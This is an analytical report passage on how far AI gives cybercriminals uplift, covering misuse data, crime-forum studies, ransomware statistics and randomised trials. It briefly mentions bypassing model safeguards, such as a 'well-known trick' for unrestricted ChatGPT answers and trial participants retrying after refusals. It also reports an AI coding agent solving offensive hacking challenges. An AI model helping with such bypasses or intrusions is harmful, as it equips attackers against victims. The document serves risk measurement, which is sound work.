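Verizon's researchers wanted to know whether attackers were using AI for well-documented techniques or rarely seen ones. MITRE's catalogue lists known malicious programs and hacking tools and the techniques each one uses. For each technique in Anthropic's data, the researchers counted how many of these programs and tools used it. They assumed that techniques with lower counts were rarer in real attacks.

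The median was 55 programs. Fewer than 2.5% of the 9,897 observations involved a technique with one known example or none. The exceptions included tampering with the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect so far has been to automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

Verizon's executive summary repeats these figures, and they fit Anthropic's reasonably well. Verizon's median account used 15 techniques, compared with 16 in Anthropic's slightly larger set. But Anthropic's set has 13,873 observations, about 4,000 more than Verizon's, and its 39 extra accounts can explain only a small part of that difference.

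Verizon probably left out some kinds of preparation, including writing malware, the most common activity in the data. MITRE's entry for writing malware, *Develop Capabilities* (2020), lists more than 40 examples, all of them groups or campaigns rather than programs, since programs don't usually write malware. If two-thirds of Verizon's 793 accounts wrote malware, as in Anthropic's set, this entry alone would have produced more than 500 observations with no known program, but Verizon classed fewer than 250 observations in total as rare. The test therefore seems to cover what the malware was meant to do, such as hiding files, but not writing it.

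The test also could not have found an entirely new technique, because every observation had to match something already in MITRE's catalogue. Verizon notes that "rare" in its analysis means uncommon within that catalogue. The finding that attackers mostly use familiar methods agrees with what Google and Anthropic reported from their own cases, but it is not independent evidence that AI has produced nothing new.

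Verizon also compared Anthropic's data with its own breach records. Phishing was the most common AI-assisted technique for getting into a system in Anthropic's data, at 44%, but it was the way in for 16% of the breaches in Verizon's records, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against the organisations in its data.

This comparison is more useful than the rarity figure for judging uplift because it concerns what happened to victims, but it is still rough. Phishing could keep the same share of breaches while the total number grew. Verizon's breach records also end in November 2025, three months earlier than its data from Anthropic, and they don't cover fraud against individuals, where better-written messages may help more.

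### Rarity and substitutes

Some alternatives to Claude certainly exist, such as the leaked ransomware builders. But the catalogue's count of 55 known programs is a poor measure of what any one attacker could have used instead.

Many of the programs were never for sale. The catalogue includes AsyncRAT, an open-source tool for controlling other computers, but also custom spying software that MITRE links to particular state-backed groups. If 50 of the 55 programs belonged to intelligence services, a petty criminal would have at most five to choose from.

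The counts also depend on what security companies publish. MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings* warns that published reports favour new and interesting techniques over routine ones, and that some techniques are harder to observe. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 public sources and found that a third of the techniques appeared in none of them. A technique with one known example may be rare, or it may be common but underreported.

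A common technique can also be far beyond a particular person's ability. Security specialists have documented dozens of programs that hide malicious code inside legitimate software, but a novice can't write another just by reading about them. The work of GTG-5004, the seller of AI-built ransomware, would count as ordinary under the rarity test, however much the seller depended on Claude.

The test also doesn't measure scale. Sending fake invoices is one of the most familiar kinds of fraud, yet the invented invoice fraudster gained a great deal from his chatbot compared with having no AI. This kind of uplift means doing a familiar thing more often, faster or in better German, which a measure of rarity would miss. Verizon's conclusion that AI is automating and scaling up known techniques may well be correct, but the rarity figures support only the claim that the techniques are known. To show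 that attackers had scaled them up, Verizon would have needed to know how many attacks they carried out before they used AI.

Rare techniques are no more reliable as a sign of uplift. Someone who asks Claude about tampering with a computer's start-up software may be an expert saving time or a beginner whose code will never run. Rarity is most useful to defenders deciding whether they need new kinds of protection. On that question, the result is fairly reassuring for attacks up to early 2026, though Verizon warned that AI was changing so quickly that its assessment might be out of date by publication.

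### From counts to uplift estimates

Three kinds of additional data would make it possible to estimate uplift from accounts like these.

The most basic missing information is what each person had done before using AI. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the path to causing harm as a ladder. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, and AI can supply some of the missing ones. Anthropic's data shows which rungs people asked for, but not which ones they already had. Earlier malware, forum posts or attacks would help fill that gap where investigators can link them to an account.

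A person's record is not enough by itself, because attacks may become more or less common for other reasons. Researchers would also need similar attackers who did not use AI. Suppose attackers who started using Claude went from two victims a month each to six, while a matched group without AI went from two to three over the same period. The estimated uplift would be three victims a month per attacker, the first group's increase of four minus the second group's increase of one. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which becomes harder to believe as AI spreads and the remaining non-users become more unusual.

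Anthropic could avoid some of this difficulty by using its own bans. It knows when it closed each account, so it could compare groups it had just banned with similar groups banned a few months later. If the first set of groups kept attacking at the same rate, Claude was probably adding little beyond what they could get elsewhere. Because banned groups would often switch to a rival model, the comparison would measure the effect of losing Claude, not of losing AI altogether. Groups that opened new Claude accounts would make that effect look smaller.

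Either comparison needs data on outcomes, such as the number of victims, the money lost and the time from first access to data theft. Anthropic sees only part of this, but Verizon collects incident records from almost a hundred organisations and had more than 22,000 confirmed breaches for its 2026 report. The two companies compared overall patterns in their data but did not match individual accounts to breaches. Matching even a few dozen accounts would show whether people with high ARiES scores went on to harm more victims than people with low ones.

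## Criminal forums and crime statistics

An AI company's records cover only the people who used its model. Criminal forums also contain posts by people who tried AI and gave up, and by people who recommend something else. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied how forum users had taken up AI by the end of 2025. They found few signs that it had transformed cybercrime, though it had helped with spam and some kinds of fraud.

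### The forum study

The researchers, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, used CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels spanning more than 15 years. They searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it) and found 97,895 threads started between 1 November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Two people analysed about 3,200 of these by hand, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

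The title names two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents let one person run a whole criminal business by providing the services that criminals now buy from one another. In "vibercrime", chatbots help people write code and handle routine administration. More beginners join and skilled criminals get more done, but the business stays much the same. The researchers concluded that even vibercrime might overstate the change so far.

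Beginners seemed to gain little. Many asked for free access to WormGPT and similar products, which sellers advertised as chatbots without safeguards, but hardly anyone described doing something useful with them. People who appeared to run one such product admitted in 2024 that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that a well-known trick would get equal or better answers from ChatGPT itself. In early 2025, a user posted a method for using DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, to help hide malware from Microsoft's antivirus software. Another user replied that if this was the next generation of malware, threat analysts would have an easy job.

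People who could already program benefited more from chatbots, mostly by using them to look up errors and write routine code. One forum user warned that without some knowledge of programming, you can't tell which part of the code has broken or even ask the model to fix it. Much of the successful coding was for legal jobs or hobbies.

AI made more difference in crimes that already relied on producing text and images in bulk. Some users filled spam websites with generated articles to earn advertising money, and others made social media bots look more human. One fraudster described answering victims in a cloned voice and occasionally appearing on video calls with a false face. In 2023, a seller offered fake nude pictures of real women at $1 each. People still reported doing a lot of manual work, such as rewriting generated articles so that Google would not rank them lower.

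AI also hurt some of these businesses. Owners of spam sites complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and romance scammers said potential victims were turning to chatbots for company. When everyone can produce more spam, each piece of spam earns less, so a tool can help every spammer who adopts it without making spammers as a group much richer.

The researchers' choice of threads makes their negative finding about coding more convincing. They used a small AI model to look for discussion of vibe coding, and it picked out about 2,600 of the threads they read by hand. If many forum users had been learning to write malware this way, these threads would have been a good place to find them. Most of the uses in spam and fraud came up in the other 600 threads, which the researchers sampled at random from the whole collection or from its topics.

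### What forum users would otherwise have used

Forum threads often show what alternatives to AI a user had, which company reports rarely do. One user spent an hour looking for a script to download emails and tried ten that did not do what he wanted, then got a working one from ChatGPT on the first attempt. OpenAI would have seen only a simple request for a script, but the forum post shows that he knew how to find free substitutes and that the ones he tried did not meet his needs.

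More often, the existing substitutes for AI were good enough. Most people on the forums still worked with ready-made scripts, website templates and instructions, which others sold cheaply or gave away once they had become less effective. A novice who can download a working attack tool has little reason to build one with a chatbot. The researchers also argue that coding rarely held these businesses back, and that finding customers, getting money out and avoiding bans mattered more.

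For some crimes, the archive also shows what people did before AI. Fraudsters who sell sexual chats under a false identity were using packs of stolen pictures and automated videos long before ChatGPT. A generated picture is a modest improvement on those, though it would look like a breakthrough if we assumed the fraudsters had no pictures before.

But the posts contain no count of victims or money lost, so they can't show how much uplift AI provided. They record what people chose to write about their own success, and Hughes and colleagues caution that people are bad at judging how much a tool has improved their productivity.

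### People the forums leave out

The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out state hackers, organised crime groups and invitation-only circles, where the most capable attackers are likely to be. Successful criminals may also keep quiet. One forum user said that the few people who succeed at selling pictures of AI-generated models would never want to draw attention to their work.

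The researchers reply that if AI had brought large gains, forum users would have started selling AI-based tools and guides, as they usually do with anything that makes money. The researchers found no such market for running botnets (networks of hijacked computers) or for managing other attack services. This is a good argument about cheap, high-volume crime, where selling a method often pays better than using it. It is weaker for a gang with a few valuable targets, because the gang would lose its advantage by sharing its methods.

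A search for AI terms would also miss people who used AI without mentioning it. GTG-5004, who sold ransomware on dark web forums in 2025, had no obvious reason to tell customers that Claude had written it.

Forums are also becoming less useful as a source. Police seized the XSS forum in July 2025 and the RAMP forum in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (2026). Between early 2025 and early 2026, public advertisements for access to hacked company networks fell from about 620 a quarter to about 370. The security company ZeroFox thinks the sellers moved to private channels. If so, a forum study that covered 2026 could find less AI use even if criminals were using AI more.

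The 2026 cases of AI agents carrying out intrusions mostly concern different people and a later period, so they don't contradict the study. A few dozen capable attackers could do great damage without changing what thousands of forum users talk about. But these cases make it risky to apply the study's findings to late 2026. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw, but within a year Google and Anthropic had both reported attackers who apparently did this.

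The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that the researchers' message to industry was "don't panic yet". They were more worried about companies adopting poorly secured AI agents, which criminals could attack with little skill. In that case, AI would increase crime without giving the attackers any uplift, since they might not use a model at all.

### The 80% ransomware claim

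Forum posts can't show what share of attacks depended on AI, and neither can the 80% figure from the working paper that MIT withdrew. Siegel and colleagues linked 2,272 attacks to AI by counting every listed attack by eight groups, whether or not there was evidence of AI use in each one.

The paper's total of 2,811 exactly matches the combined 2024 total for the ten groups in another of its tables, so it isn't a count of all ransomware attacks either. The 80% is therefore the share of attacks by ten selected groups that came from eight of them, all but Play and Medusa.

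The evidence that the eight groups used AI was also poor. Gooding (2025) noted that none of the US government security advisories cited in the paper mention AI. The paper listed such advisories as its sources for LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and Black Basta, which account for three-quarters of the 2,272 attacks. For Akira, it cited a web page warning that the group was poised to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is not evidence that the group used AI in 2024. A security company did describe FunkSec as powered by AI, but FunkSec was responsible for only 74 attacks.

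Some coverage made the claim stronger. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks, but the original paper's figure was for attacks by groups that supposedly used AI. A reader could easily assume that AI had caused the attacks.

Even if all eight groups had used AI in every attack, the share attributable to AI could be almost anything up to 80%. If AI made the difference in one in 20 of their attacks, it would account for about 114 of the 2,811, or 4%. If it made the difference in half, the share would be 40%.

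The paper's own table shows little sign of a surge. The ten groups' attacks rose by only 2% between 2023 and 2024, from 2,751 to 2,811, and LockBit's fell from 1,151 to 815. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) explains that police disrupted LockBit in 2024, so the fall doesn't show that AI was useless to the group.

Siegel responded to the criticism by saying that the use of AI in ransomware was growing and that "we should find a way to measure it", TechRadar reported. That would be worthwhile, but even counting AI use is hard. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts an attack as AI-enabled if the attacker used AI in any way to support it, which would include having a chatbot correct the grammar in a ransom note. The paper found no public source with complete data on attacks on large financial firms.

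### What should change if uplift is large

Using crime totals avoids having to decide which attacks involved AI. If models have made criminals much more effective, the number of victims, total losses or both should eventually rise, unless something else offsets the effect.

| Total | How AI could raise it | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Victims that ransomware gangs claim | More attackers, or more attacks by each | Police action, competition between gangs, false claims |
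| Ransom payments | More victims, or more persuasive demands | Victims' willingness to pay, a few very large payments |
| Network intrusions | Faster discovery of weaknesses | Security updates, defenders' use of AI, insecure new products |

Payments are a poor measure of the number of attacks. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 firms one year and 40% pay, then attack 1,500 the next year and 27% pay. Attacks have risen by half, but payments have only risen from 400 to 405. Real victims do seem to be paying less often. Help Net Security cites an estimate by Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency payments, that 28% of ransomware victims paid in 2025, the lowest rate on record.

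Average and median ransom payments can also move in opposite directions. Coveware, a company that handles ransomware cases, found that in one quarter the average payment fell 45% to just over $1 million, while the median rose 167% to $400,000. A few huge payments can raise the average, so it could fall even while the typical paying victim paid more.

Defenders' use of AI complicates the choice of baseline. Suppose attackers' AI would double the number of successful intrusions, but defenders' AI stops half of them. The total is then the same as if neither side had AI, but twice what it would be if only defenders had it. Intrusions can therefore stay flat even when AI gives attackers large uplift.

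### The 2026 ransomware figures

Claimed ransomware attacks have risen. Comparitech, a research firm, counted 2,627 from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). Comparitech counted 1,122 in November, the highest monthly figure so far, according to the magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Hit Record Monthly High in November* (2026).

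These are mostly claims that gangs made on their own websites to put pressure on victims. The organisations concerned had confirmed only 247 of the 2,627 attacks when Comparitech published its count. Some claims are also old. A group called DeadLock listed most of its victims in one batch in July, apparently from earlier attacks. Other companies' counts for the same three months range from at least 2,381 (ZeroFox) to 2,894 (Nord Security).

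The size of the increase depends heavily on the period used for comparison. ZeroFox's total for July to September was only 14% above its previous record, from late 2025. The same months of 2025 seem to have been unusually quiet, since another security company, ReliaQuest, found that the number of victims listed on gangs' websites rose by 50% in the following quarter (Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Victim Numbers Rise, Despite Drop in Active Extortion Groups*). Part of Comparitech's 61% increase is therefore probably a recovery from a low point.

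Nord Security attributes the quieter period to police action against LockBit, BlackCat and RansomHub. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) reports two other explanations from the company for the rise in attacks. Gangs increasingly steal data without encrypting it, which takes less work, and competition between gangs has grown. The founder of The Gentlemen appears to have fallen out with the Qilin gang over money, then lured former colleagues away by offering them 90% of each ransom instead of the usual 70% to 80%. The Gentlemen's operator is also known to rely heavily on AI, so the group's growth could come from either its higher payouts or its use of AI.

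Several researchers attribute part of the rise to AI. NCC Group, a security company, linked October's increase to attackers using AI to find vulnerabilities quickly. Comparitech's Rebecca Moody said a group called N0n, which appeared in September and claimed 124 victims in November, shows what AI makes possible. But experienced criminals can also grow quickly under a new name, and NCC Group warned that the new groups may include such people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026).

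The timing of the rise in ransomware doesn't settle whether AI contributed to it. In data from the security company Black Kite, the sustained rise began in October 2025, and disclosures over the next six months were 60% higher than in the previous six (Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026)). The rise began before most of the known intrusions by AI agents, but some criminals were already using agents.

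If AI caused all of Comparitech's 61% increase, about 38% of the attacks in July to September 2026 would not have happened with the AI of a year earlier. The true share could be much lower, given the other explanations. It could also be higher if police action and better defences would otherwise have reduced attacks. The figures are consistent with substantial uplift, but they don't distinguish it from the effects of a recovering and more competitive criminal market.

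Prices may eventually be more informative. Basic access to a hacked company network cost about $1,427 on average in early 2023 and less than $500 by the third quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security. Prices should fall if AI has made break-ins easier, but they would also fall if criminals had stolen more passwords than they could use. Hughes and colleagues suggest using prices to measure safeguards too. If sellers can charge more for fake nude pictures, models may have become harder to misuse.

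### Crime before and after ChatGPT

The most direct attempt to find AI's effect in crime data is by Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*. They compared weekly reports of malicious activity before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using this model:

reports = β0 + β1 × time + β2 × (1 after release, 0 before) + β3 × weeks since release + error

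Here β1 is the trend before the release, β2 is any sudden jump at the release, and β3 is the change in the trend afterwards. Extending the first two terms past the release gives an estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT.

One dataset came from AbuseIPDB, a website where network administrators report internet addresses involved in hacking, spam and similar activity. It covered about 464 million reported addresses from January 2022 to October 2023. The jump was 1.12 million a week, about a quarter above the level expected from the earlier trend. The other dataset came from Chainabuse, where people report cryptocurrency scams. The jump there was about 722 reports a week, or about 700 after adjusting for the price of Bitcoin.

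Both jumps are statistically significant, but they came suspiciously fast. Criminals needed time to hear about ChatGPT and work out how to use it, so a gradual rise would be more plausible. In the AbuseIPDB data, the estimated effect instead shrank after the initial jump. The estimate of β3 was −16,670 per week, which Luu and Samuel call trivial next to the jump, but over the 48 weeks of data after the release it would remove about 70% of the jump. The estimate is uncertain, and the true decline may have been zero.

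By contrast, Fortune (2023) reported that Darktrace, a British security company, saw little change in the number of attempted attacks on its customers in the month after ChatGPT reached a million users. But the share of phishing emails with malicious links fell from 22% to 14%, and the emails' language became 17% more complex. These figures are consistent with attackers changing their methods without attacking more often, though a month of data from one company can't rule out a wider increase.

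Other events could also explain the jumps. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, leaving many worried customers for scammers to target, and controlling for Bitcoin's price would not fully remove that effect. Reports also rise when more people know about a reporting website or connect their security software to it. The study has no comparison series, such as reports of a crime that chatbots can't help with. If those reports had jumped in the same week, ChatGPT would be an unlikely cause of the jumps. Luu and Samuel advise caution about inferring causation.

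### Bans as natural experiments

A sudden ban on a model allows a better comparison, because some people lose access while similar people elsewhere keep it. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023 over privacy concerns, and several research groups used the ban to study software developers. None of them measured crime, and no published study appears to have used a ban or withdrawal of a model to do so.

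The results for developers still give some idea of what to expect. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that developers in Italy were 8.7% less productive immediately after the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output fell sizeably but soon recovered, apparently because people had found ways around the block. It examined the use of Tor, software that hides where a user is connecting from, as one possible route.

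People who get round a ban make its measured effect smaller. If half the developers had kept using ChatGPT and lost nothing, an average fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of about 17% for the other half. The larger figure would better estimate what ChatGPT was worth to someone who lost it, but a government considering a ban would want the smaller one, since it includes people who evade the ban. Criminals are probably better than most developers at getting round a national block.

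*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, during the ban. The estimates therefore measure the effect of losing one chatbot in 2023, and they would understate the value of AI as a whole to these developers.

Measuring crime in the same way would be harder. An Italian fraudster's victims can live anywhere, and most attacks on Italians probably come from people abroad, who kept their access to ChatGPT. Italian crime figures might hardly have changed even if the ban had stopped every fraudster in Italy. Researchers would have to sort attacks by the attacker's location. AbuseIPDB's reports include internet addresses that indicate a country, but attackers often work through hijacked computers, so the address may belong to another victim.

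## Experiments and risk models that supply a comparison

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who works with AI and who works without it, so the two groups should be alike in skill, patience and motivation, apart from random variation. The success rate of the group without AI is then a measured estimate of how often the AI users would have succeeded without it. Misuse reports, forum posts and crime totals contain no such estimate. Each person in a trial is observed either with AI or without it, so the trial measures AI's average effect on a group, not its effect on any one person.

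Hacking competitions illustrate the problem that random assignment solves. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes a 72-hour contest in which about 73% of 120 teams using AI agents finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. But the teams chose which kind to register as, and a team organised enough to set up AI agents may have been better at hacking anyway. Random assignment would have put strong and weak teams in both groups. At another event from the same organiser, 33 of the 54 teams with accounts for AI agents finished in the top 100. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, the people who brought AI were those who least needed help.

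### The RAND trial

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. Some participants were novices, and others were more technical, including some with a background in cybersecurity. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants with access used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the steps themselves.

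The challenges formed three attack chains, each made up of the steps in a complete attack. Together, the chains covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

| Effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points more | 5 percentage points more |
| Speed of those who finished a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
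| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI |

The effects on completing a whole chain and on speed were generally not statistically significant. Even an 18-point gain can be uncertain in a trial of this size. In a hypothetical trial with 40 novices using AI and 40 working without it, if AI raised completion from 30% to 48%, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 39.

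The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors in both estimates. Aguirre and colleagues call it limited evidence that AI helps novices more. Technical participants may also have gained less on the easiest chain because more of them could complete it without AI.

An 18-point gain alone is not enough to determine what share of the successes depended on AI, because that share also depends on how many people would have succeeded without it. The lower bound from the earlier formula, the gain divided by the success rate with AI, varies widely across these hypothetical rates of success without AI.

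| Completion without AI | Completion with AI | Minimum share of AI users' successes that depended on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 64% |
| 30% | 48% | 38% |
| 60% | 78% | 23% |

Participants were randomly assigned to have AI or not, but the speed figures need particular care because they cover only those who finished. If some weaker participants finished slowly, and only because they had AI, they would lower the AI group's average speed. The figure of 2.2 would then understate how much AI sped up the novices who could have finished without it.

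AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. This could affect the number of attackers as well as their success rate, since a beginner who gets past the first obstacle may keep going. But everyone in the trial had already agreed to try, so it doesn't show whether AI leads more people to start.

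Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up attempts. The trial therefore measured how much models helped with their safeguards working, and someone with an unrestricted model might have gained more.

### When almost nobody finishes

The lack of a significant difference on the harder chains is weak evidence of how much AI multiplied people's chances of success. Suppose 1% of people could finish a chain without AI and 3% could with it. In two groups of 78, we would expect about one person to finish without AI and two with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. But among 10,000 would-be attackers, the same rates would mean 300 successful attacks instead of 100.

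The result is more informative about the absolute gain. The researchers would have seen it if AI had enabled even a third of participants to finish the harder chains. Most people like these could not finish them with a 2025 chatbot and a few hours of work.

A trial would need much larger groups to detect small changes in a rare outcome. For a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 5%, it would need roughly 470 people in each group. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, it would need almost 4,000 in each. A cheaper option is to record how far participants get, so that someone who completes seven steps out of ten counts for more than someone who gives up at the start.

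In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues used this approach with 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at eight hacking tasks. Novices with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). When the researchers calculated an effect for each task and combined the eight results, the difference was not statistically significant. They think eight tasks were too few for that analysis.

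In their study, weaker performers gained most. Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. If the researchers ranked people by their unaided results, part of this gain could be chance, because someone who has a bad day without AI will tend to do better next time anyway.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), by contrast, found that experts who handed whole tasks to AI wrote better prompts and got better results, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. Some beginners did use AI successfully to learn. AI may therefore help novices most when it supplies something they can use directly, such as working code, and help experts more than novices when the user has to direct it.

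### The same challenges with newer models

The models in the RAND trial are now well out of date. In spring 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge.

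This was not a randomised trial, but the earlier trial provides a baseline. In that trial, almost nobody finished the harder chains in eight hours, even with a chatbot. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, so it is good evidence of large uplift on these challenges compared with having no AI. It doesn't show how much Claude Code adds for someone who could use a rival company's agent.

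Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. That is plausible, but researchers, not novices, ran the agent, and they occasionally had to deal with unresponsive processes. In one case, a model also built on another model's earlier progress on the target. The targets had known weaknesses and no defenders, so success rates against real organisations could be much lower.

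Models have improved further since then. The AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models exceeded this trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Even at the estimated rate, the tasks would be about ten times as long in December 2026 as in August 2025. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the institute's December test of OpenAI's newest models did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned novices to work with or without agents as capable as these.

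### A laboratory trial in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer trial of about the same size in biology, where the concern is that AI could help novices produce dangerous viruses. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on harmless tasks that modelled parts of making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

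Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The true rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. As in the RAND trial, partial progress showed more sign of a benefit, with the AI group ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

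The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The speed comparison included people who never finished, so it avoids the problem with the RAND speed figures. After seeing the data, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

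Results differ greatly for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Novices had trouble getting correct answers on some tasks, and may not have known enough to recognise the wrong ones.

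These differences are a reason not to use the laboratory result as an estimate for hacking. A chatbot's user still has to do the lab work by hand, but an AI agent can run the commands for an intrusion itself. The laboratory trial also used models without their safety filters, while RAND's participants often met refusals, so the AI groups in the two studies received different kinds of help.

### Risk models without a trial

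Trials can't cover most serious attacks. Nobody can randomly assign a state intelligence service to spy without AI, for example. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from December 2025, instead estimates the annual harm from nine kinds of attack by multiplying its four factors:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

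Because the four numbers are multiplied together, annual harm would almost triple if AI raised each of them by 30%. Overestimating each number by 30% would inflate the estimate of annual harm by the same factor.

For the baseline, the researchers used threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate each number in a world where AI gives attackers no significant help. They then estimated how the numbers would change if attackers used models with particular scores on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking-competition challenges, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities.

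| Input | Where it came from | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Models' benchmark scores | Tests on Cybench and BountyBench | Measured |
| Share of ransomware attacks that begin with a software flaw | A Sophos survey | Measured, among the firms surveyed |
| Number of attackers at baseline | Published figures combined with assumptions | Mostly judged |
| Effect of AI on ransomware against small firms | Nine human experts | Judged |
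| Effect of AI on the other eight kinds of attack | AI models playing the part of experts | Judged |

The baseline for ransomware against small firms relies heavily on judgement. The researchers assumed that the main ransomware operations had about 700 affiliates, of which about 200 were capable groups of around ten people. They assumed that 40% of these groups attacked firms of the right size and that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data. Finally, they applied the survey's figure of 29% for attacks that begin with a software flaw. This left about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40.

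Each group would make about 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. The best guesses imply 2,000 attempts a year in total. Using the lowest figures for both the number of groups and the attempts per group would give 75, and using the highest would give 20,000, but both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction.

The effect of AI is harder to estimate than the baseline. The paper acknowledges that no objectively verifiable data connects a benchmark score to a change in any of these numbers. The nine human experts gave their estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. For the other kinds of attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated estimates in the roles of five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

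The researchers compared both methods on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts and the humans gave similar estimates of the chance of success, but the simulated experts gave much lower estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers. The humans' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts. Either group could be wrong, since nobody has measured the true figure.

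The models estimated that AI available in late 2025 increased harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs. Estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

Part of this fall may come from the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, which can lower the average even if the best guess stays the same. With the formula the researchers used for quantities, a best guess of 10 and a range of 1 to 40 gives an average of 13.5. The same best guess with a range of 8 to 12 gives an average of 10, about a quarter lower.

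The researchers chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the result of seven out of nine doesn't mean that AI increases the harm from most kinds of cyberattack. They also assumed that attackers had full access to the AI models' abilities, and they did not include new defences. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The risk models are more useful for showing which assumptions matter and where experts disagree.

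### From a trial to a ransomware seller

The RAND trial offers only a limited comparison for judging how much Claude helped GTG-5004, the seller of AI-built ransomware. The seller resembles the trial's novices in some ways, and novices gained 18 points on the easiest chain. But completing that chain meant carrying out an attack, while the seller's main task was to write software for other people. The trial doesn't estimate how many novices could write such software with or without AI. It also doesn't cover the buyers, whose alternatives to the ransomware determine how much harm it added.

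Time makes a large difference. RAND's volunteers had hours, while the seller worked on the product for months. More time could reduce uplift, because someone without AI could learn the basics or keep trying until the code worked. It could also increase uplift if that person stayed stuck while someone with AI made steady progress. A one-day trial can't show which would happen.

The seller also chose the project and was trying to make money. People who choose a criminal project may be more persistent than volunteers doing an assigned task, so they may need less help to get started. But a criminal may give up when a safer or easier way to make money comes along.

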